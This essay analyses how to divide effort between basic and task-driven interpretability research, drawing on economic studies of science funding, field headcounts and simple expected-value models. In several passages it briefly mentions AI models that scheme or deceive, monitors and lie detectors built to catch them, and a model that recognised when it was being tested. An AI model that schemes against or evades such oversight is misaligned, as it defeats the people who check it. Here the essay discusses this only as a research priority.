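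This comparison has several limits. A patent may cite a paper that the inventor never needed, and most patents never lead to a useful product. The NIH had already rejected many proposals, so the comparison covers only basic research that passed expert review. Even the NIH's most basic projects concern living things, so they have a fair chance of mattering to medicine. In that respect, they are more like studies of how language models represent concepts than like number theory.

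### Long grants and early failure

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the terms of research funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds people instead of projects. It supports them for five years at a time, usually renews the first term, and gives those it drops about two years of reduced funding. A standard NIH grant funds a specific project, typically lasts three to five years, and is hard to renew without early results. The paper compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on the NIH. It gave more weight to those in the second group whose earlier records were most like those of the HHMI scientists.

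The HHMI scientists published about 39 per cent more papers than would otherwise have been expected, and about 96 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. An increase in both big successes and failures is what one would expect if the scientists felt free to take risks.

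HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its committees may have seen promise that did not show in a publication record. HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige, so the longer grants may not fully explain the study's result. Even if they do, the result is about tolerance for early failure, which can benefit applied researchers too. HHMI's scientists still face a demanding review after five years and can lose their support. The study therefore supports lengthening the time between reviews for some researchers, but not abolishing reviews.

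### Why companies fund too little basic research

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private firms would neglect basic research even if it were an excellent investment for society, because a firm can rarely capture all the benefits of a scientific finding. Suppose a study would cost $20 million and its result would be worth $10 million to each of five firms. Society would gain a net $30 million, but no single firm would pay for the study, because it would lose $10 million. Nelson expected large firms with many kinds of products to do more basic research than others, since they are more likely to have a use for whatever they find.

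Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that research results are hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Research is also risky, and a firm has no good way to insure itself against failure. Arrow thought these problems were worst for basic research, whose main use is as a starting point for other research.

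Companies that build large AI models are closer to Nelson's exceptions than most firms are. Their models have so many uses that almost any general fact about neural networks could help, and some companies publish such facts, as Anthropic did in its study of a shared workspace in language models. But Nelson and Arrow would still expect companies to do less basic research than society needs, and to prefer questions whose answers give them an advantage.

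But the argument applies to some task-driven work as well as to basic research. A test that exposed scheming models would protect many people who are not customers of the company that developed it, so the company has too little reason to pay for it, just as it has too little reason to pay for a theory of features. A probe that lowers the cost of monitoring is different, because the company keeps the savings. A charity or government should therefore be wary of projects that a company would fund anyway, whether they are basic or not.

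Project Hindsight gives some reason to doubt that knowledge flows freely to whoever needs it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that the Defense Department had supported 95 per cent of the useful knowledge, directly or indirectly, although industry and other federal agencies had funded about 40 per cent of the relevant science and technology. The teams of military specialists who did the study may have found military research easier to trace. Even so, people who need knowledge for a special purpose such as AI safety may have to fund much of it themselves.

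### Basic research with a use in mind

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes classified research by whether it was meant to produce general understanding and, separately, whether it was meant to be useful. He thought it was a mistake to put basic and applied research at opposite ends of a line.

| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks general understanding | Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur, on microbes |
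| Does not | Careful description or collecting | Thomas Edison, on electric light |

Pasteur helped found microbiology while trying to stop wine and milk from spoiling and people from falling ill. Stokes called such work use-inspired basic research and wanted governments to support more of it, alongside pure basic research like Bohr's.

The study of five artificial features in two dimensions is closest to Bohr's work, and Gemini's probes are closest to Edison's. Anthropic's workspace study fits with Pasteur's because the researchers asked a general question and then used the answer to audit and train models. Google DeepMind's exploratory projects, which can seek understanding in settings that matter for safety, are meant to fit there too.

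Hindsight offers some support for this kind of research, although it predates Stokes's book by three decades. Many of the weapons relied on advances in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of the research in each area was independent of any particular weapon, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that the people guiding it were acutely aware of the problems facing design engineers.

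Stokes sorted research into types and illustrated them with examples, but he didn't measure which type produces more. His second question, whether the research is motivated by its possible uses, can also have two answers for the same project. A scientist may study how electrons move in a crystal out of interest, while the agency funding the work wants a better radar. This arrangement works well as long as the agency doesn't insist that the scientist share its reasons.

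### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 the US Congress passed an amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, that barred the Defense Department from funding research unless it had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield did not oppose basic research, but he thought universities had become too dependent on the military and wanted civilian agencies, above all the National Science Foundation, to fund it instead. A year later Congress relaxed the rule to allow research that the defense secretary judged to have a potential relationship to a military function or operation.

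Some research did find a new sponsor. In 1972, for example, the National Science Foundation took over a group of university materials science laboratories from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the military agency that had also funded much of America's early computer science. ARPA moved towards projects with clearer military uses, and many computer scientists later blamed the amendment for this change.

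It is hard to say how much of the change the amendment caused. Protests against the Vietnam War were also driving the military and the universities apart, and research budgets were already under pressure. George Gamota, a Defense Department official, told a symposium in 1980 that "a number of factors" had weakened the relationship from the mid-1960s to the early 1970s, according to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*. The weakening had therefore begun before the amendment. Historians also cannot count the discoveries scientists would have made under the old rules.

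A relevance test may also change how people describe their research more than what they do. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* discusses a review of the scientific and military objectives of 111 military contracts and grants at Stanford. The same project could have one description for colleagues and another for the sponsor. The critics who carried out the review still thought the system did harm. They objected that standards from outside science heavily influenced which projects went ahead, which they considered acceptable in industry or government but not in a university.

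An interpretability researcher who must name a goal for every project could do the same by adding a paragraph about deceptive AI to a study of attention heads. The study would go ahead, and the funder would learn little from the added paragraph. Google DeepMind's demand for a proxy task is harder to satisfy with words alone, but it puts more pressure on work that has no task yet.

The amendment did less damage than it might have because scientists could turn to another funder. Hindsight's researchers had found that several valuable contributions came from scientists who left their group after colleagues disagreed about the merit of their approach, and found money elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. If one interpretability team adopts strict rules about tasks, people with other ideas can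 apply to another team, unless every large team and charity has adopted the same rules.

### What carries over to neural networks

The record gives the critics some support. Basic research has contributed to many useful technologies, people often can't identify its users in advance, and companies have too little reason to fund it. All of this is probably true of interpretability too. The record is much less helpful about timing.

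In TRACES, nonmission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. If half of all useful basic findings reach a tool within 20 years, and an unused finding is equally likely to be taken up in any year, only about 16 per cent would reach a tool within five years. If interpretability moves four times as fast, half would. A funder who expects dangerous AI soon therefore needs to know how much faster interpretability moves than physics or medicine did.

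There are good reasons to expect interpretability to move faster. Potts points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists are not put off by a much harder subject. An interpretability researcher can copy a model, change one component and rerun it on the same input in seconds, which a biologist can't do with a patient. Bau adds that researchers can inspect every calculation in a network and every moment of its learning. They don't need to build a particle accelerator or wait for patients to recover, and others can often repeat an experiment on an open model the same week.

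But networks are still hard to understand, even though researchers have been able to read every weight and activation since the field began. They still disagree about what a feature is. Google DeepMind lists several obstacles that better access would not remove, including self-repair and the possibility that features may be spread across several layers. Models also increasingly work through long conversations and use outside tools, so much of what needs explaining no longer happens in a single pass through the network. In physics and medicine, a new instrument often removed the main obstacle. Interpretability mainly lacks ideas about how to summarise what researchers can already see, and nobody can say how long those ideas will take to develop.

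Neural networks also change faster than the objects of most sciences. A discovery made about the human heart in 1950 still applies to hearts today, but a detailed description of one language model may not apply to its successors. Only more general findings could still be useful after delays as long as those in older sciences.

Interpretability also differs in that companies do some of its most prominent basic research, whereas Nelson and Arrow worried that companies would not do basic research. These companies have access to models that outsiders can't examine, so an independent scientist with a generous five-year grant might still be unable to look inside the most capable systems. Companies also decide which results to publish, so outsiders can't tell how much basic work is going on or which questions have already been tried without success. Independent funders can help most with questions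 that don't require access to companies' models, such as the mathematics behind Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem.

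## Deciding how much effort basic work should get

To judge whether basic interpretability research is starved, we need to know how many people do it. The most detailed estimate is in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Arb sorted AI safety work into about 70 agendas and estimated how many full-time researchers most of them had, counting two half-time people as one. The table lists ten interpretability agendas. The last column, which does not come from Arb, roughly classifies each agenda by its usual purpose.

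| Agenda | Subject | Full-time researchers | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Circuits and algorithms inside models | 100–200 | Basic |
| Sparse coding | SAEs and similar tools | 50–100 | Basic, but mixed |
| Learning dynamics | How structure forms during training | 10–50 | Basic |
| Representation geometry | The shapes in which models arrange concepts | 10–50 | Basic |
| Causal abstractions | Whether a model carries out a given algorithm | 10–30 | Basic |
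| Monitoring concepts | Detecting concepts such as deception in activations | 50–100 | Task |
| Activation engineering | Steering | 20–100 | Task |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Safety problems, using simple tools | 30–60 | Task |
| Extracting latent knowledge | What a model knows but does not say | 20–40 | Task |
| Lie detectors | False or deceptive statements | 10–50 | Task |

The midpoints add up to 305 people on mostly basic work and 240 on mostly task-driven work, so basic work has about 56 per cent of the total. If the errors all ran in one direction, its share could be as low as 34 per cent or as high as 77.

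The basic share depends as much on how projects are classified as on the counts. Arb's sparse coding category includes the study by Kantamneni and colleagues that tested SAE probes against baselines, and its reverse engineering category includes a project to build AI agents that audit models. Both were at least partly task-driven. If all of sparse coding counted as task-driven, the basic share would fall to 42 per cent.

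Two theoretical programmes close to interpretability are much smaller, with 1 to 10 people each. One, heuristic explanations, tries to predict a model's rare behaviour from a formal account of how the model works. The other, natural abstractions, studies how concepts form and when one system's concepts translate into another's.

### How far to trust the counts

Arb spent only about two hours on each agenda, and the same person can appear under several. Neel Nanda, for example, is listed under pragmatic interpretability, lie detectors, monitoring concepts and comparing versions of a model. The figure for pragmatic interpretability is especially doubtful. A leftover category called "other interpretability" has the same ten names and the same range of 30 to 60, so one entry may be a copy of the other. Arb also admits that it mostly finds work that is clear enough to write a paper about. It therefore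 probably misses more basic research than task-driven research, since a basic project can go on for months before there is anything to publish.

Another count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), lists about 600 technical safety researchers by organisation, a number that has grown by about 21 per cent a year. The organisations labelled "interpretability" have 122 people, but the labels are crude. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, while Google DeepMind's 30 are under miscellaneous research and OpenAI's 15 under language model safety. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university thinks the count leaves out many people like him. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had "a couple of hundred people", which is lower than Arb's ranges imply.

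Funding is harder to track than headcount because Arb names funders but does not compile the amounts. Its lists still show which funders each agenda depends on. Sparse coding has had money from "everyone, roughly", including the large AI companies, while the funders listed for learning dynamics are all charitable (Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds). Headcounts also leave out computing power, which matters for a project like OpenAI's sparse models because they need at least 100 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

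Arb's survey covers the year to 30 November 2025, ending just before Google DeepMind announced its change of direction. It can serve as a baseline, but only a second count using the same method for 2026 could show whether people have moved to task-driven work. Arb thinks the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. If everyone who joined in one year went into task-driven work, the basic share would fall from 56 to 47 per cent even if nobody left basic research.

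### The claim that basic work is over-supplied

The Google DeepMind team expects interpretability to have more curiosity-driven basic science than its value justifies, because many researchers find that work the most appealing. The team has the impression that most people in the field do not take a pragmatic approach. But it accepts as fair the objection that ambitious reverse engineering may not be overcrowded, and says this is "pretty hard to tell". People used to talk about reverse engineering a great deal, but the team isn't sure how many were doing it.

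Arb's figures support the team's impression if only the people under "pragmatic interpretability" count as pragmatic. But people who build probes, steering vectors and lie detectors should probably count too, since these are the tools the team recommends. Including them makes the two sides close to equal, so the figures support the impression much less.

Even good counts of researchers would not settle whether basic work is over-supplied, because that also depends on the value of what they do. The appeal of basic work explains why many people might choose it, but not why their work would be worth less. Other incentives draw researchers away from basic work, since companies employ many of them and have products to test. A commenter under the team's post thinks that AI safety historically leaned too far towards principled approaches, and that the current generation may lean too far the other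 way.

The team also distinguishes curiosity-driven work from reverse engineering. The field might have too many people exploring whatever interests them and too few working out how models organise their computations. If so, a funder who cut all basic research to fix the first problem would make the second one worse.

According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though it still needs people. Someone who agrees might move money from basic interpretability to another part of AI safety without changing the funding for task-driven interpretability.

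### Choosing between a safe project and a long shot

To compare a basic project with a task-driven one, a funder has to estimate each project's chance of success, the value of success, and the chance that the basic result will arrive in time to be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task-driven project has a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 1, so its expected value is 0.5. The basic project has only a 3 per cent chance of success, but success would be worth 40 if it came in time. If the chance of that is q, the basic project's expected value is 0.03 × 40 × q = 1.2q, which makes it the better choice if q is above about 0.42. If its chance of success is 1 per cent instead of 3, its expected value is at most 0.4, so the task-driven project is better whatever q is.

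So the decision can depend on whether a long shot has a 1 or a 3 per cent chance of success, which is hard to learn from experience. If each project had a 1 per cent chance, all of a funder's first 50 projects would fail about 60 per cent of the time. With a 3 per cent chance, that would still happen about 22 per cent of the time. After 50 failures, the funder should be more pessimistic but could not rule out the higher figure.

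A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suspects that this is where the two camps disagree. The commenter thinks people who want to abandon ambitious work mostly doubt that any existing agenda is promising. The commenter would call an agenda promising if it could yield results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems. By that standard, research that seems very limited today can still be worth pursuing. But allowing ten years raises the chance of success and lowers q, so the longer horizon helps only if the result would still be useful by then.

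A funder also has to consider how much the next researcher would add, which may be less than the average. Suppose 20 people do basic research. The ten who took the best questions each have a 3 per cent chance of success, and the other ten each have a 1 per cent chance. Even if every result would arrive in time, the average basic researcher contributes 0.8, compared with 0.5 for someone on a task-driven project. But a 21st basic researcher would probably do no better than the weaker ten, who contribute 0.4 each, and so would be more useful on a task. Google DeepMind can therefore agree that part of the field should do basic science and still ask the next person to do something else.

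Crowding reduces the value of task-driven work too. If five teams are already building lie detectors, a sixth might have only a 10 per cent chance of adding anything, for an expected value of 0.1. Even the weaker basic questions would be worth more than that if q were above 0.25. Effort is best divided when one more researcher would be equally useful on either side. That division shifts whenever one side becomes crowded or a new kind of model creates new problems.

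### What a time limit cuts off

Basic projects may also take longer to look promising. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that projects that eventually succeed take 12 weeks on average to show a first sign of success, and that the chance of seeing that sign is the same each week until it appears. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of these projects that show a sign within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/12). This is 15 per cent after two weeks, 28 per cent after four and 49 per cent after eight. Christina Lu's group, which searched for a month or two before finding its "Assistant" direction, would be fairly typical.

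A team that stopped every project with no sign of promise after two weeks would therefore lose about 85 per cent of its successes. Google DeepMind's team replies that the limit is a reason to check in, not an automatic stop. It says researchers who still have ideas can decide to continue, and the period should be longer where results come slowly, as when developing new architectures. Its main worry is that many researchers drift, spending too long on unproductive work. It thinks recognising great ideas is harder than persevering with them.

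Under these assumptions, a supervisor who looked only for results after two weeks would learn very little about which ideas are great. If one project in ten would eventually succeed, two weeks without results lowers a project's chance of success only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent, and twelve weeks without results lowers it to about 4 per cent. A real check-in also uses other information, such as whether the early experiments made sense.

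Stopping could still be the right decision, because a new project would have the full 10 per cent chance. Suppose a researcher has 24 weeks and can start new projects at no cost. Twelve two-week attempts would find 0.18 promising projects on average, and two 12-week attempts would find 0.13. The short limit finds more even though it cuts off most of the projects that would have worked.

The result reverses if the researcher needs three weeks to learn a subject before any sign can appear. The two-week attempts then turn up nothing, and the 12-week ones turn up about 0.11. A short limit also requires twelve ideas as good as the best two. Such a limit therefore suits quick experiments on a model the researcher already knows. It does more harm in mathematics, or in a study that must first train its own models. For these projects, a better first check is whether the researcher has learned enough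 to say what a success would look like and when to expect it.

### Leaving the work to AI researchers

Whether basic research produces answers in time depends partly on how soon AI systems can do the research. Africa (2026) describes three scenarios for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the slowest, this length doubles about every seven months and reaches about 2.5 days by April 2027. In the fastest, it doubles every 90 days and reaches 15 to 18 days, and by the middle of 2027 human researchers mostly manage AIs. In the middle scenario, people can by then give AI systems open-ended experiments that last about a week, but not a full cycle of research.

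OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* The post's author forecasts that AI will speed up most research on making models more capable tenfold before it does the same for safety research. Capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. If the forecast is right, people who wait for AI to do safety research will be studying much more powerful models by the time AI can do that work.

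How much time a group loses by waiting depends on whether AI can speed up work on the particular question. Suppose a question would take a group five years, and that in three years AI systems will be able to do the same work ten times as fast. A group that waits for them will have its answer after 3.5 years. A group that starts now will have two years of work left at that point, which the AI systems will finish in about ten weeks, for a total of 3.2 years. Starting now saves less than four months. But if AI can't speed up the work at all, waiting delays the answer by the full three years.

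So the questions most worth starting now are those AI will be slow to take over and those where a few months could matter. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a May 2026 post by a newcomer to AI safety, offers a self-described rough ranking. It gives each of ten fields two scores out of five, one for how easily someone can check the results and one for how much AI companies would gain from automating the field.

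| Field | Ease of checking | Incentive for companies | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight (supervising AIs on work people find hard to judge) | 3 | 5 | 1st |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 4 | 2nd |
| Theoretical alignment | 1 | 2 | 9th |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems) | 1 | 1 | 10th |

Interpretability's top score for ease of checking comes almost entirely from task-driven work. The author is thinking of steering vectors, probes and SAEs, which an AI could improve by trying many settings and checking how the model behaves. The author thinks new methods will probably still need human insight, although they might come from many small improvements or much more computing power. If the two kinds of work were ranked separately, task-driven work would be near the top and basic work some way down.

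One commenter argued that AI will take over all research fields at about the same time, once it can do broad exploratory work, because research depends on a core of general skills. The author replied that AI will pick up some skills, such as writing code and reviewing work, sooner than others, and that fields which rely on those skills will be automated first. Another commenter thought that the hardest parts of alignment to automate are also the most important, with comprehensive reverse engineering as a possible exception, but did not believe that current language models could make new advances even there.

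If the author is right, people should gradually leave the work of beating baselines to AI systems and spend more of their own time on basic questions. Google DeepMind asks the next researcher to do nearly the opposite. The two views are compatible if task-driven work is more useful this year and basic work becomes the better use of people later. If the first commenter is right, the order in which the two kinds of work are automated gives no reason to prefer either.

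Some parts of basic research look easy to hand over to AI. Mathematics is the clearest case, because software can check a proof no matter who wrote it, as it did for Peng and colleagues' theorems. Finding circuits could be another, once researchers agree on how to test whether an explanation is correct. An AI can then try thousands of explanations and keep the ones that pass. Choosing the test is much harder to delegate, because an AI that optimises for a bad test will produce convincing explanations that are wrong.

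Before any of this, people have to confirm that the AI agents are not scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines a plan for using AI agents to align later and more powerful systems. People would first build agents that can do experimental safety work, and confirm that they are not scheming. The agents would then help build the case that each new generation is safe. Confirming that an agent is not scheming is the kind of job for which tools seem most likely to need answers from basic science. If people need those answers before they can trust the agents, they can't leave all of the basic work to the agents.

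*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts that people will almost certainly have to automate some safety research eventually, because it is already neglected and companies will automate the research that makes models more capable. It calls for technical preparation to start now. Much of that preparation would be neither purely basic nor purely task-driven. The forecast about speed, for instance, recommends building benchmarks and model organisms and writing research proposals for AI systems to carry out. A good proxy task would help an AI system do research for the same reason it helps a person. Better versions of Leo Gao's measures of whether an explanation is right would also help, and developing them is basic research.

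### Choices for funders, teams and newcomers

A funder can divide its money between basic and task-driven work without working out the ideal share for the whole field. It can compare the best basic proposal it rejected with the weakest task-driven proposal it accepted, and swap them if the basic one seems more valuable. It should also compare the best task-driven proposal it rejected with the weakest basic one it accepted. When no swap looks like an improvement, the division is as good as the funder's own estimates can make it.

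Charities should also subtract whatever would have happened without their money. If a company would do the 50 per cent project anyway in four cases out of five, a charity that pays for it adds only 0.1. The basic project with a 3 per cent chance is then the better choice as long as q is above about 0.08. This favours research that companies are not already paying for, such as learning dynamics, over more work on SAEs. It also favours task-driven projects that no company would fund.

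Funders are well placed to collect the missing data by asking every grantee what the project was for, how many weeks passed before the first promising sign, and why it ended. The answers would gradually replace the invented figures of 3 per cent and 12 weeks with real ones and show whether task-driven rules are ending basic projects early. Some basic projects need more time than a normal grant allows, so a funder could reserve a few longer grants for them, with a demanding review at the end.

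A company team has models and training data that outsiders can't examine, so its most valuable basic projects are the ones nobody else could do. A company can also divide the work between teams. Arb lists two at Anthropic, an interpretability team under Chris Olah and a "model psychiatry" team under Jack Lindsey. At the end of an exploration period, Google DeepMind's team likes to have the researcher talk to someone outside the project, which is a sensible safeguard for both basic and task-driven work.

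Companies can specialise too. A commenter under Gao's essay was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, and thought the field would benefit as long as both kept publishing. Gao replied that the essay was his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team, so outsiders should be careful about assuming that one company has basic research covered.

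Academic groups usually can't study the most capable models, but they can do plenty of other work. Google DeepMind believes its approach works well outside companies, because prompting, steering and probing need less computing power than more elaborate methods. Another commenter under Gao's essay proposes nearly the opposite: a laboratory that would fully understand one-layer language models before moving on to two layers and then four. Companies are unlikely to do this work, but its findings might apply only to tiny models. To check, the laboratory could record its predictions about each larger model before studying it. If the predictions kept failing, it would know after two or three sizes that its findings did not carry over.

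Newcomers have the most to gain from fast feedback. Google DeepMind thinks curiosity-driven research is harder than focused work and needs better judgement about which leads to follow. It advises anyone who has explored several times without confirming anything interesting to switch to focused work for a while, since the skills they learn will make later exploration more productive. It often recommends that people early in their careers mix the two by choosing a tentative task, exploring for a few days and then deciding whether the task still makes sense.

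The team worked this way when it read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training. It set two tentative goals: to find strange behaviour and to learn whether training causes models to recognise tests. It found that the model sometimes recognised tests and sometimes showed what looked like frustration, as in the remark "My trust in reality is fading". The work had been much less productive before the team had a goal.

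The newcomer who ranked the fields drew a different lesson and is leaning towards governance, evaluations and building organisations, partly because AI seems less likely to take over that work soon. That concern is reasonable in planning a career, but on its own it is a poor reason to avoid task-driven interpretability. Someone who spends a year testing ideas against baselines will get better at recognising bad explanations, and will still need that skill if AI systems start producing thousands of explanations. Learning only how to raise scores on a task would be riskier, since AI may soon do that better than people.

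### Signs that the division is wrong

Basic research probably has too little support if:

- several teams run into the same unexplained failure, such as steering that works on one model but not on its successor, and nobody has a project to explain it;
- other groups succeed with projects that a team had stopped at a check-in;
- reviewers reject studies aimed at understanding because they beat no baseline;
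- most large teams and charities choose projects by the same rules.

It probably has too much if:

- researchers extend their projects again and again without naming a prediction that could fail;
- a measure keeps improving and nobody can say what a given score means;
- urgent safety problems go unstudied although prompting or a probe might solve them, which Google DeepMind says is often the case with new problems;
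- several groups are working on the same basic question by the same method while others have nobody.

Signs from both lists can appear at once. For example, too many people may be refining SAEs while too few study circuits. Moving people from one basic question to another would then do more good than changing the share of effort that basic research gets.
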